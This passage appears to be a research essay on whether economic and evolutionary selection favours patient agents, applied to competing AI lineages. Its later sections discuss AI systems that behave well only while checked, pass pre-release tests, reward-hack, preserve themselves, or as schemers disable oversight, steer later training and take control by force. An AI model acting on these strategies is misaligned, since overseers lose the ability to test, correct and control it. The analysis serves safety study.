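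Foresight would not protect such an agent from ruin. It would know the odds and still accept them, because it values a tiny chance of a vast fortune more than a good chance of a moderate one. If there is no final date, each extra bet is worth making, but an agent that never stops will end up with nothing. It could commit in advance to stop after a hundred bets, but whatever limit it considered, it would prefer to allow one more.

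A patient agent with linear goals would bet differently if its resources had a ceiling. If it could never own more than a million times its starting wealth, staking everything on each bet would give it a 1 in 27,000 chance of reaching the ceiling. Growth-optimal betting would get it there almost surely, typically in about 700 bets. A patient agent would prefer this slower strategy, while an impatient one might still stake everything. So linear goals lead patient agents to ruin only when the possible gains remain very large compared with what they already have.

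An agent with many copies could also spread its risks. Suppose that a million copies each stake everything on separate bets. If each copy keeps its own winnings, only about one will have any money left after 27 bets. If they instead pool their winnings after each bet and divide them equally, their joint wealth at first grows by almost 20% per bet. Blume and Easley argue that in any finite group of overconfident traders that does not pool its wealth, every trader's share eventually shrinks to almost nothing. They are replying to Bradford De Long and colleagues, who argue that such traders can prosper as a group because a few of them get lucky. Pooling would not help copies that share one model and so all make the same bet.

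Growth-optimal betting is itself too risky for many purposes. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which investors made 700 favourable bets, each with an average profit of 14%. Growth-optimal investors ended with more than 100 times their initial wealth in 166 of 1,000 runs, but in the worst run they turned 1,000 dollars into 18. Investors who staked half as much exceeded 100 times their initial wealth in only one run, but were much less likely to lose most of their money. Samuelson objected that the method maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and Ziemba agrees, so it is not irrational to bet less. Selection still gives a growing share of wealth to growth-optimal investors, whatever their goals.

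Evolutionary finance is a branch of economics that studies competition between investment rules without modelling investors' preferences. In one model, by Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and colleagues, everyone reinvests the same fraction of their wealth, so patience does not affect the outcome. The winning rule is to divide wealth among assets in proportion to each one's expected share of the total payoff.

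### Where the survival index fails

The formula for the survival index assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. Blume and Easley show that if the economy keeps growing at rate g, the index gains an extra term, (1 − σ)g, where σ is the strength of an agent's preference for smooth spending. Of the two agents compared earlier, the less patient one (discount rate 5%, σ = 1) wins out over the more patient one (discount rate 2%, σ = 4) once growth exceeds 1% a year. The much faster growth that some economists expect from automation would make differences in σ more important than most differences in patience.

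Accurate traders can also lose if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot bet on some things they disagree about. In an example by Blume and Easley, two equally patient traders start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one trader always expects it to triple. That trader therefore saves more, and by the tenth period the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth has fallen to about 2.5%. If a second asset let the accurate trader bet against the optimist, the optimist would lose everything. In another example, by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, the only assets are money and one risky investment, and a trader who is both accurate and patient disappears from the market.

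Blume and Easley's example is illustrative and its numbers are contrived, but markets for the distant future are very incomplete. Hardly anyone sells a contract that pays out if a particular technology succeeds in 2080, so an agent that correctly judges the technology's chances may have no way to profit from others' mistakes.

Optimists can survive even in complete markets if they have *recursive preferences*, which allow the dislike of risk and the preference for smooth spending to vary separately. The usual formulas use a single number for both. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) showed that, over a broad range of plausible values for these two attitudes, agents with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones or even come to dominate.

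Borovička's 2013 working-paper version explains how an agent with mistaken beliefs can survive. When that agent has lost nearly all its wealth, prices reflect the other agent's beliefs, so many assets look underpriced to the mistaken agent. It expects high returns, and if it is willing enough to postpone spending, it saves a larger fraction of its wealth. It may then "outsave" its extinction even if it invests badly. According to QuantEcon's online lecture on the model, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, the two agents can coexist only if their aversion to risk is greater than their preference for smooth spending. If it is smaller, and neither agent has a decisive advantage, luck determines which of them takes over. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, added limits on borrowing and found numerically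 that agents with mistaken expectations still survive.

Both agents in Borovička's model have the same discount rate, so neither cares more about the future. One saves more only because it expects higher returns on its investments. If heavy savers came to hold a growing share of wealth, that would therefore not show that selection favours patience, since they might be saving more because they are optimistic about returns.

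### Forecasts about the distant future

In these models, poor long-range forecasting reduces the advantage of patience less than one might expect, even though a patient AI system cares most about what it predicts least well. In Blume and Easley's more general version of the survival index, I measures how well an agent predicts the next period, given everything that has happened so far. A patient system that cares about the year 2100 could therefore invest for a month at a time, revise its forecasts and invest again, without ever betting on what will happen in 2100.

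The objection matters more when a system has to commit its resources for a long time, for example by building a factory around one technology. Suppose a patient system's discount rate is 4 percentage points below its rival's. Over 20 years, this adds 0.8 to the logarithm of its wealth relative to the rival's. If the patient system divides its wealth between two technologies as if one had a 90% chance of success when both are equally likely to succeed, it loses 0.51 on average and stays ahead of a rival that divides its wealth evenly. If it is 97% confident, it loses 1.08, more than it gained from patience. Learning helps little, because a system that makes one such bet every 20 years gets only five results in a century. Patient systems would therefore do best if they kept their commitments short or held their long-range opinions with little confidence.

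Forecasting errors change which system wins only if competitors make different ones. If a patient system and a short-horizon system forecast with the same underlying model and place the same bets, their errors cancel out and the difference in patience remains. A patient system that forecasts badly could also buy better forecasts from a system whose only goal is to answer the current question.

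## Biological models of how natural selection sets discount rates

The market models fix investors' discount rates from the start and show which investors keep their wealth. Some biologists and economists instead ask where discount rates come from. If genes affect how willing an animal is to put off a benefit, selection should favour the discount rate that leads to the most descendants, and a model can predict that rate.

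*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, was one of the first papers on how natural selection sets people's discount rates, according to Collins's *Natural selection and saving* (2013). In its model, the population grows until the environment can support no more, and only people with the preferences that best promote reproduction remain. These people act as if they valued the welfare of every later generation as much as their own, so their discount rate between generations is zero. They follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, which gives the highest consumption per person that a society can sustain from one generation to the next.

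### Rogers's two per cent

The anthropologist Alan Rogers reached a different answer by adding sexual reproduction. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), he considers a mother who can give up something now to benefit her daughter one generation later, when the daughter will be the age the mother is today. The daughter will then have the same prospects of having children as her mother has now, so those prospects cancel out of the comparison.

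Suppose that a rare gene makes mothers give up one unit for this purpose, and that the daughter receives B units T years later. The daughter has only a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, so on average the gene gets half the benefit. If the population is growing at a rate g, each extra birth T years from now will also be a smaller share of the total, by a factor of e^(−gT). The gene spreads if

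½ × B × e^(−gT) > 1.

It breaks even when B = 2e^(gT). An investment that pays interest at a rate i turns one unit into e^(iT), so the break-even interest rate is

i = (ln 2)/T + g.

The human population hardly grew until the last few centuries, so Rogers sets the population growth rate, g, to zero. If a generation lasts 30 years, the value of a benefit then halves every 30 years, a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. Rogers uses the generation length of 28.9 years recorded in Taiwan in 1906 and gets 2.4%, which he considers close to observed long-term interest rates.

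He also calculated how the rate should vary with age, using birth and death records from several populations. A 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year, but a benefit 20 years away at an average of 3.2%. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age should discount at about 2%.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title, support this general approach but show that the 2% figure does not follow from it. One difficulty is that mothers have children at different ages. By Rogers's reasoning, a mother of 20 saving for her newborn's twentieth birthday would break even at an interest rate of 3.5%, while a mother of 30 saving for her newborn's thirtieth would break even at 2.3%. But a single interest rate cannot equal both. At 3%, the younger mother should save nothing for this purpose, and the older one should save more than she does.

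Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers treats all children as equally valuable to their parents' genes, although a child who receives more help is more likely to survive and reproduce. His formula for the interest rate also ignores the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit arrives. In their example, people live for at most three periods and parents can help their children in various ways. Parents do help, but they never make the kind of transfer on which Rogers's calculation depends. The factor of one-half still affects how much parents give, but it does not determine an interest rate.

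### What changes when copies are exact

The one-half in Rogers's formula is the chance that a child carries a parent's gene. If q is the chance that a successor keeps a trait, imperfect inheritance adds ln(1/q)/T to the discount rate. With exact copies, q is 1, so this term disappears. Rogers notes that Hansson and Stuart found no discounting between generations because they assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents.

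This gives some support to Christiano's point that humans pass on their values badly. But generation length matters as much as the accuracy of each copy. The table applies Rogers's term to a human family and three hypothetical AI lineages.

| Lineage | Chance that a successor keeps the trait | Length of a generation | Value lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human family | 50% | 30 years | 2.3% |
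| AI system copied exactly | 100% | any | none |
| AI system slightly altered in each new version | 99% | 4 months | 3.0% |
| AI system retrained from scratch | 50% | 1 year | 50% |

An AI lineage that goes through 90 generations in 30 years would discount its successors' future more than a human family does, even if each version has a 99% chance of keeping a trait, because the small chance of losing the trait compounds with each generation. Copying an existing model file preserves its traits exactly, but a lineage that has to survive repeated retraining might gain very little from investing in distant successors.

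Exact copying may not make agents more patient in every respect. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) models parents who divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. A child of two parents has only a half chance of inheriting a rare gene from the parent that carries it, while an exact copy always has it. Selection therefore favours sexually reproducing parents who keep more for themselves, and live longer, than parents that made exact copies would. Because they have more reason to plan for their later years, sex may well make them more patient. The result would carry over to AI systems only if making a copy shortened the life of the original, for example by using computing power that the original needed to keep running.

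In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks whether human culture has already escaped the limits of genetic inheritance. He accepts that Rogers's factor of two per generation roughly matches financial returns, and wonders why nations, religions and firms, which do not reproduce sexually, don't take advantage of such high returns. He again blames poor long-term planning, though he thinks cultures have learned to act for the long term in a few areas, such as winning converts. A reader's comment below the essay offers a simpler explanation: people discount the future mainly because they age, which gives them little reason to leave much to their future selves. If so, software that does not age would lack the main source of human impatience, however it reproduced.

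### Growth plus mortality

Even an agent that never ages and makes exact copies loses something by waiting to reproduce. It may be destroyed before it does so. And offspring produced today can themselves reproduce in the meantime. In a population that grows by 10% a year, an agent needs 1.1 offspring next year to match the effect of one offspring now. If the death rate is μ, these two costs together give

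favoured discount rate = g + μ.

Robson and colleagues derive this rule from an example with two periods. An animal is certain to be alive in the first period and has a chance p of surviving to the second. It divides a fixed amount of food between the two, and each additional unit of food in a period adds less to the number of offspring than the last. If λ is the factor by which the population grows each period, the division that makes λ as large as possible is also the one that maximises

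offspring in the first period + (p/λ) × offspring in the second if the animal survives.

The animal need not know anything about growth rates. Those whose behaviour fits the formula simply leave more descendants than the rest.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) connects the rule to choices that biologists can observe. An agent should wait as long as the reward for waiting grows faster than its discount rate. An animal that becomes more fertile as it grows should therefore put off breeding while its fertility is rising by more than g + μ a year. Animals should breed earlier where more of the young die or where the population is growing quickly. Robson and colleagues see a similar pattern in birds, which usually face fewer predators than ground-dwelling mammals of the same size and invest more in maintaining their bodies and raising their young.

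Selection could favour an extremely high discount rate in AI systems. Suppose that the number of running copies doubles every four months and that each copy lasts six months on average, though actual retirement rates may be very different. Doubling three times a year is a growth rate of 3 × ln 2, or 2.08 a year, and an average life of half a year is a death rate of 2 a year. The favoured discount rate is the sum of the two, about 4.1 a year. A copy made a year from now then counts for e^(−4.1), or just under 2%, of a copy made now.

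The doubling time in this calculation has to be that of the population after shutdowns are subtracted. If each surviving copy instead made another about every four months, before subtracting shutdowns, growth would be only 0.08 a year. The discount rate would be 2.08, and a copy made a year later would count for about 12% as much as one made now.

In this simple case, g + μ is the rate at which each copy makes new ones. More frequent shutdowns therefore do not raise the favoured discount rate unless the survivors also copy themselves faster. If the death rate rises from 2 to 3 a year while copying continues as before, growth falls from 2.08 to 1.08 and the sum stays at 4.08. Rogers similarly found that, for people, a life expectancy of 20 years gave nearly the same pattern of discounting as one of 80, because a population with so many deaths can maintain its size only if it also has many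 births.

The discount rate that selection favours would fall once the population ran out of chips or electricity and stopped growing. It would be 200% a year if copies still lasted six months, and 10% a year if they lasted ten years. AI systems need not start near these rates, and selection would need time to change the rates they start with. Tannira and Bettencourt note that developers of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards, choose the discount factor mostly for computational convenience.

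### Two meanings of patience

In the saving models, agents with low discount rates come to own everything, while the biological rule seems to favour high rates. The two results are compatible because the discount rate applies to the timing of spending in the saving models and to the timing of reproduction in the biological models.

An agent's patience can mean thrift, which is consuming little and reinvesting the rest, or willingness to wait for a larger return. Selection favours thrift at any growth rate, because resources used for present enjoyment produce no copies. It favours waiting only if the delayed return exceeds what copying would have produced in the meantime.

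For example, suppose three AI lineages start with the same computing power, and each could double its numbers every four months. The first copies itself as fast as it can and is eight times as large after a year. The second spends half its gains on what it enjoys now, so it grows half as fast and is only 2.8 times as large. The third cares most about the distant future and puts everything into a year-long research project, which makes it five times as large. Both fall behind the first. The research project would have been the better choice if it had made the third lineage ten times as large, or if copying had added only 10% a year.

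The evolved discount rate therefore corresponds to the interest rate in the saving models, not to a saver's own impatience. Even the most patient household in Becker's economy would turn down a project that paid 4% if it could earn 6% elsewhere, and doing so would not mean it cared less about the future. Similarly, a system that cared only about the year 3000 should copy itself quickly while copying offered the best return and turn to slow projects once growth had slowed, so rapid copying alone is not evidence of a short goal horizon.

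The minimum return that justifies waiting also depends on whether other copies in the lineage can take over a project's results. If the results are lost when the copy working on them is shut down, the project must produce about 59 copies after a year to be worth one copy now, because e^4.08 is about 59. If other copies can take over the results, it need produce only eight, because the lineage loses much less when a copy is shut down. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2010) reaches a related result for a one-sex population. When there is a system of transfers between generations, and ignoring waste and inefficiency, the interest rate equals the population's growth rate, with no separate term for mortality.

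### Individual and shared hazards

The models so far assume that individuals die independently of one another. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2009) studied shocks that kill many individuals at once, such as a drought, an epidemic or a hard winter. They found that these shocks can push the discount rate favoured by selection above the sum of population growth and average mortality.

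Shocks that hit a whole population at once also slow its growth. Suppose that half of all newborn animals survive to breed, and that each survivor leaves 2.2 offspring. If each animal's survival is independent of the others', the population grows by 10% per generation. Suppose instead that 90% survive in good generations and 10% in bad ones, and that the two are equally common. On average half still survive, but the population multiplies by 1.98 in a good generation and by 0.22 in a bad one. After one of each it has 44% of its original size, so it shrinks by about a third per generation. The same mathematics applies to a gambler who stakes too much on each bet, and Robson and Samuelson's 2008 working paper shows that it applies to populations in general.

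These shocks raise the favoured discount rate relative to average growth because a disaster that kills the same fraction of every lineage doesn't change any lineage's share of the population. Shares change only between disasters, when the population is growing fast. The blog post *Impatience and aggregate risk* describes an extreme case where a population doubles each year until a disaster kills everyone. The expected population stays constant, but people's discount rates can matter only while the population is doubling, so selection favours the rate that suits a doubling population.

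In the AI example, suppose that about once a year, at random, a failure destroys 80% of all copies in every lineage. Average growth falls from 2.08 to 0.47 a year and average mortality rises from 2 to 2.8, so their sum falls from about 4.1 to 3.3. But selection still favours a discount rate of about 4.1, because the failures give no lineage an advantage. The result would be different if developers restored only some lineages from backups.

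Robson and Samuelson hoped that shared shocks would help explain why people are so impatient. Estimates of yearly discount rates run as high as 12% to 20%, while mortality among hunter-gatherers ranges from about 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty, and average population growth was close to zero for most of human history. Populations could have grown much faster between occasional collapses and still averaged close to zero. But for collapses alone to account for even a 12% rate, populations would have had to grow by about 8% a year between them, which is faster than people can reproduce. Shared shocks therefore explain at most part of the gap between the estimated discount rates and what mortality and average growth would predict.

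Whether a hazard counts as shared depends on which systems it affects. Shutting down one copy matters little if the rest of its lineage keeps the resources it saved. If a developer retires a whole model, all its copies disappear together and rival lineages gain. A lineage with a one-in-five chance of being retired each year should discount more, so a year-long project would have to return at least ten times the resources put into it, instead of eight. A disaster that hits every lineage equally does not raise this threshold.

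Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, make a similar distinction for human families. A family that replaces each member who dies can disregard individual deaths when discounting the future, but having more children does not protect it against human extinction. In their model, a family of constant size that values its descendants equally has a discount rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. They call it a paradox that a greater risk of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it.

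Selection may not correct this. Suppose one AI lineage grows faster by taking risks that could destroy every lineage, including itself. As long as disaster doesn't happen, the reckless lineage gains on the careful ones, and if it does happen, no careful lineage survives to benefit from its caution. So competition could favour lineages that protect their own resources while endangering the whole population.

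### Selection for speed at a frontier

The advantage of copying early fades once a population runs out of room, as most eventually do. Hanson has long been interested in populations that keep finding room. In a 1997 mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, he asked whether evolutionary pressure would change what humanity's descendants want, and recommended Hansson and Stuart's paper. A year later, in "Burning the Cosmic Commons", he considered civilisations spreading from star to star. If nothing can travel faster than light, the colonists at the outer edge will be descended from those who got there first. He argued that this selection for arriving first would eventually determine how frontier colonists behave, including how long they stay in each place, how many ships they send out and how fast the ships fly.

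The effect could be strong. Suppose habitable systems are 10 light years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. Colonists who stay for a century before sending out new ships advance 10 light years every 120 years. Those who stay for a thousand years, building a richer society at each stop, take 1,020 years to cover the same distance. After 10,000 years the faster group has spread more than 800 light years and the slower one less than 100. The slower group may have far more people and wealth in each system, but any system it reaches in the faster group's path is already occupied.

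Leaving too early would also be a mistake, because colonists need time to build ships that are fast and numerous enough. Selection at the frontier therefore favours the length of stay that moves the edge outwards fastest, even if a longer stay would eventually support many more descendants. Colonists who cared about the distant future could keep up if they left just as promptly and were willing to use up each system's resources to do so. Those who wanted to preserve what they found would fall behind, leaving the frontier to colonists with values similar to the locust-like ones Carlsmith describes. Behind the frontier, where no unclaimed systems remained, growth would slow and waiting could be an advantage again, but only for whoever held the resources the first colonists had left.

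## Whether selection favours patient motives or only patient behaviour

Selection acts on what agents do, so it can favour one motive over another only if the two lead to different behaviour. A colonist that leaves promptly for the next star because it cares about the distant future arrives no sooner than one that leaves just as promptly because it enjoys travelling. This is easy to miss in the saving models, where a household's discount rate determines how much it saves. An AI system might reinvest everything because it cares about the year 3000, because it likes growing, or because its training rewarded reinvestment. These systems would look the same until circumstances changed, and might then act very differently.

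### Indifference among patient values

Christiano claims that selection does not favour some values over others among capable long-term planners. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and its rival wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first agent started making people happy straight away, the rival would expand unopposed. The first agent would do better to gather resources just as the rival does, or join with others to stop the rival, and use what it had gathered later. Until then the two grow at the same rate, and both gain on agents that use their resources as they get them.

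This works for agents that can put off everything they want, but some values don't allow delay. An agent that wants to protect the people alive today, for example, has to spend on them while the competition is still going on. How much this disadvantages the agent depends on how much it spends. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Christiano calls the selection pressure trivial for AI systems that would devote only a millionth or a trillionth of their resources to helping weaker agents get what they want. The formula from the saving models supports his claim. An agent that gave away a millionth of its wealth each year, and otherwise matched its rivals, would take 4.6 million years to fall from half of all wealth to 1%. At 1% a year, the same fall would take about 460 years.

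Kindness might not always take so few resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, imagines competition so fierce that energy production heats the whole planet. Keeping people alive might then require enormous shelters, and a system that cared about them only one part in a million would not set aside enough resources to build them. Greenblatt expects AI systems to coordinate before competition goes that far.

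### Greenblatt's two claims about long-run power

Greenblatt was replying to Eli Tyre, who had argued that AI systems will differ in their goals, compete for resources and build successors. Those that are better at seizing resources, and build successors that are too, will spread. Tyre expects that after many generations, the values that were fittest early on will shape everything that follows, and that a slight concern for humans is especially likely to have disappeared. Greenblatt answered that selection should ultimately favour only "mostly caring about long run power", because an agent with that concern can do whatever the competition requires, even if it also cares a little about people.

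An anonymous commenter pointed out that Greenblatt is a product of evolution and questioned whether he mostly cares about long-run power. Greenblatt replied that his wording had been sloppy and that he was making two separate claims. The first is that agents that mostly care about long-run power will not be selected out. The second is that if evolutionary pressure went on forever, all the remaining agents would have to act very much like these, though possibly from other motives. An agent that has never thought about the next century could therefore survive alongside agents with long-range goals if it happened to behave much as they do, so neither claim implies that agents with such goals end up holding everything.

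The commenter disputed even the claim that such agents would survive, arguing that agents that aim at long-run power often disappear in Darwinian competition, because a long-run benefit is worth nothing to an agent that does not survive the short run, and short-run and long-run interests often conflict. For example, ruthless people may rise to the top of a tribe, but tribes exist only because selection made most people nice enough to live together. Greenblatt asked why an agent that cared about long-run power would not look after its short-term survival as a means to that power.

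This is a good answer if the agent is capable. A patient agent has at least as much reason as a short-horizon one to avoid being shut down tomorrow, because it has more to lose. If it puts everything into a twenty-year project and cannot pay this month's electricity bill, it has planned badly, and a better planner with the same goal would have kept a reserve. The commenter's objection is stronger against agents that often make such mistakes. A simple drive to stay alive may work better for them than a distant goal, because with a distant goal they have to work out each time that staying alive is useful.

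### Growth for its own sake

Tyre therefore treats well-adapted values and far-sighted strategy as substitutes. An agent can want things that happen to make it spread, or it can want something else and work out that spreading will help. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes two possible sources of self-preservation in AI systems. One is instrumental convergence, in which an agent reasons that it can achieve almost no goal once it has been switched off. The other is Darwinian selection, which would produce self-preservation directly. Boudry thinks writers on AI have neglected selection, even though it is the proven mechanism and the argument from reasoning rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected. If he is right, a drive to persist could spread among AI systems that have no distant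 goal for it to serve.

Whether such a drive does as well as a distant goal depends on how much conditions change. Suppose two AI lineages can each become eight times as large in a year by copying themselves. The first wants as many paperclips as possible in the year 3000. The second just likes making copies and is indifferent to what happens next week. Both copy at full speed. The second may even grow slightly faster, because it uses no computing power to work out that copying is the best policy. If that reasoning lowered the first lineage's growth rate by 1%, the second would gain on it by about 2 percentage points a year.

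Now suppose research projects become available that would make a lineage ten times as large after a year, provided it did no copying in the meantime. The copier ignores them because they involve nothing it likes. The planner takes them, and its size relative to the copier's grows by 25% a year. If the planner starts with 1% of the resources and such projects keep turning up, it will hold half of them after about 21 years.

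However, a lineage that cared only about its size one year ahead could do as well as the planner that cares about the year 3000. If it kept looking one year ahead every day, it would also choose the research and would never stop to spend its gains. It would fall behind only if better projects took longer than a year to yield returns. So selection favours agents that look far enough ahead to take the best available investments, and nothing in the example favours caring about anything later. A population could end up full of systems that keep reinvesting but have goal horizons of only a year or two.

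Tyre expects the earliest AI systems to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people, so that selection will at first act mainly on what they want, and later more on how rational and patient they are. He is not confident of this. If he is right, and capable, patient planners appear after only a few generations, competition will have had little time to weaken whatever else they care about.

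### Crawford's model of competing groups

Crawford grants for much of his critique that patience pays and asks whether patient agents with good values would be the ones to gain. The general form of the replicator equation covers any number of groups:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄),

where x_i is a group's share of the population, f_i is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all the groups, weighted by their shares. A group's share rises whenever it grows faster than average.

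Crawford proves that if there are two groups and the patient one always grows faster, the patient share cannot settle below 1. At any lower limit, both groups would still be present, so the share's rate of increase under the equation would still be positive and the share would rise past that limit.

The proof depends on the gap in growth rates not dwindling away. In the equation, ln(x/(1 − x)) rises at the rate f_P − f_S, so a group's eventual share depends on the gap added up over all time. If the gap starts at 0.1 a year and shrinks by 5% each year, the total is only 2, and a patient group that starts at 1% never gets above about 7%, even though it always grows faster than its rival. Crawford makes growth rates depend only on the groups' current shares, which rules this out provided the rates vary smoothly with those shares. But new technology and new laws could shrink the gap regardless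 of the shares.

One of Crawford's figures also makes the process look too fast. He states that a patient group with a growth rate 10% higher than its rival's rises from 1% to 5% of the population within 7 periods. With rates of 1.1 and 1, the equation gives

t = ln(99/19)/0.1 ≈ 16.5 periods.

After 7 periods the group would have only 2%. If a period is a decade, the group would need about 165 years to reach 5%, not the 70 that Crawford gives. If the 10% is treated as a difference in growth factors from one period to the next, it would take slightly longer, about 17 periods. Crawford's examples with larger gaps do fit the equation.

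One of these cases includes fanatics. They start with a fifth as many members as the well-meaning patient group but overtake it after about 5 periods, when each group has 11% of the population. The well-meaning group peaks after 8 periods, when the fanatics already have half the population, and falls to about 1% by period 20.

Selection still favours patience in this example, since the fanatics also care about the far future. But the example contradicts Christiano's claim that selection doesn't depend on what patient agents want. If both groups planned equally well and put growth first, they would grow at the same rate, so the example needs a reason why fanatics would grow faster. Crawford offers several from human history. Fanatical movements have a simple, emotionally compelling message, recruit well in times of fear and keep their members through group loyalty. They are also more willing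 to seize power ruthlessly. But well-meaning people may reason better and cooperate more easily. Recruitment would matter less between AI lineages that grow by copying themselves, but ruthlessness could help them as much as it helps people.

A group can also win without ever being the fastest-growing. In another of Crawford's examples, ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% of the population each and take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. The well-meaning group starts at 5% and always grows at 1.5. One fanatical group is always growing faster, but each averages 0.92 over a full round. If each turn lasts one period, the well-meaning group has about 95% of the population after ten periods. Steady growth could similarly let a patient AI lineage outlast rivals that boom and collapse.

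### Whether caution holds patient agents back

So far the model counts everyone equally. Crawford then weights each person by influence. The same equation applies, but f is now the rate at which a group's influence grows, which he concedes is very hard to estimate. On this measure, short-horizon people may gain influence faster than well-meaning patient ones, whose doubts make them hold back from drastic action. Crawford's example of someone bolder is Donald Trump, whom he describes as probably a short-termist, and whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

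The example shows that someone with short-term aims can change the distant future, but changing it is different from controlling it. Leaving a climate agreement may alter the world for centuries without giving the person who left, or anyone with similar values, more influence a century later. The selection argument concerns who ends up with influence. Hesitation reduces a patient group's long-run influence only if bold rivals keep what they seize. Suppose a short-horizon group multiplies its influence tenfold in one bold move while a patient group holds back, but the patient group's influence otherwise grows 4 percentage points a year faster. The patient group would make up the lost ground in about 58 years, unless the move ended the competition, for example by locking in a political order or destroying the patient group.

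Crawford's point offers little reassurance to people who fear patient AI systems, because a system with a fixed goal would be cautious only about risks to itself and its plans. Short horizons alone would not make an AI agent safe either, since an agent that cared only about finishing today's task could take a drastic step without considering the long-term damage.

### Selfish effects and selfish motives

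Arguments about selection often move from what agents do to what they want without comment. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, often at others' expense, whatever it intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, fits this definition although it intends nothing. It drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. An AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody without a job is often selfish in the same sense, even if it has no wish to harm anyone.

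Yet Hendrycks predicts in his introduction that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, which he explains as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans". Being selfish by his definition does not imply lacking that motivation. Parents who look after their children out of love are spreading their own genes, so their care is selfish in its effects even though its motive is not. An AI system that cared about its users might likewise spread because developers preferred to copy systems that treat people well. It would be selfish by that definition, but people would have no reason to regret its success.

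Hendrycks's argument about constraints is stronger. An AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous agent does better whenever it can cheat undetected. Selection can act on this difference in motive because it changes behaviour. But the argument applies more to scruples than to concern for people. An agent that cared about human welfare without following fixed rules could also break a law when enough depended on it, and it could put off helping people until the competition eased. The argument also doesn't show that selection favours patience, since an agent with any goal horizon can cheat.

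In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) objects that Hendrycks fails to distinguish blind selection from selective breeding. The essay summarises a paper that Boudry wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. Dogs meet all the Lewontin conditions, but most are friendly because breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have weeded out those that attack people. Boudry argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Market competition need not change that. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers want it to be. Boudry accepts that superintelligent systems left to compete in a truly Darwinian environment could become dangerous, and that cattle and pigs still have an instinct for self-preservation after thousands of years of breeding.

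The comparison with breeding works better for behaviour than for motives. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". An aggressive dog usually bites someone eventually, but an AI system that understands its situation could behave well for as long as anyone was checking. That would take patience, because the system would have to put off pursuing what it wants.

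Suppose developers have 100 systems to choose from. Ninety care about people, nine have selfish short-term goals, and one has a selfish long-term goal. Eight of the nine short-term systems misbehave during testing because the tests offer something they want, and developers reject them. The patient system passes. Half of the remaining selfish systems are patient, compared with a tenth before. But the patient system's share of all the systems rises only from 1% to 1.1%, because the caring systems also pass. Screening of this kind raises the average patience of the remaining selfish systems, but it does not make patient systems common.

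### Different motives behind the same training score

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way of thinking about how training selects motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, restates the idea that training strengthens patterns of thought that lead to high-scoring behaviour. A pattern is therefore more likely to shape the finished system if it leads to actions that get it selected.

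Patterns with very different aims can meet this test. A *fitness-seeker*, as the follow-up calls it, wants reward, or influence over the deployed system, for its own sake. A *schemer* wants influence after training as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing code that gives the expected answers to particular tests. Of the three, only the schemer needs a long goal horizon.

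If one way of behaving scores best in training, models with any of these motives will adopt it. They would all engage in reward hacking, for example, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. A developer who sees a model do this therefore learns little about its motive. In the replicator equation, the motives then have equal growth rates, so selection does not change their mix. How often training produces patient systems would then depend on which motives arise most easily.

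In practice the scores may not be exactly equal, for the same reasons that separated the planner from the copier. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour will help it later, and if this reasoning lowers its performance even slightly, training will favour the kludge. But if the tasks keep changing, the kludge's narrow aims may stop earning rewards, while the schemer can still work out what the graders want.

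After training, the motives matter much more. A schemer might try to disable oversight, influence how developers train later models, or eventually take control by force. A kludge is unlikely to pursue these strategies, at least not competently, because they are so unlike anything in its training. A capable fitness-seeker is also a risk, since it could find inventive ways to get its reward once it had the opportunity, even if it did not care about the far future. Evidence that a system does not care about the far future would therefore rule out scheming but not every motive for taking control.

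The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out the systems' own reflection, which might turn out to be the main influence on AI motives. People's motives depend heavily on culture as well as on the selection that shaped their ancestors. Current AI systems tend to lose coherence over very long contexts, which limits any similar process among them, but better memory, continual learning and communication between copies could change that. A system that left training as a kludge might then acquire long-range goals by thinking over what it wants, or adopt them from other systems, and developers' pre-release tests would not have detected them.

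## Models of AI populations that depend on people

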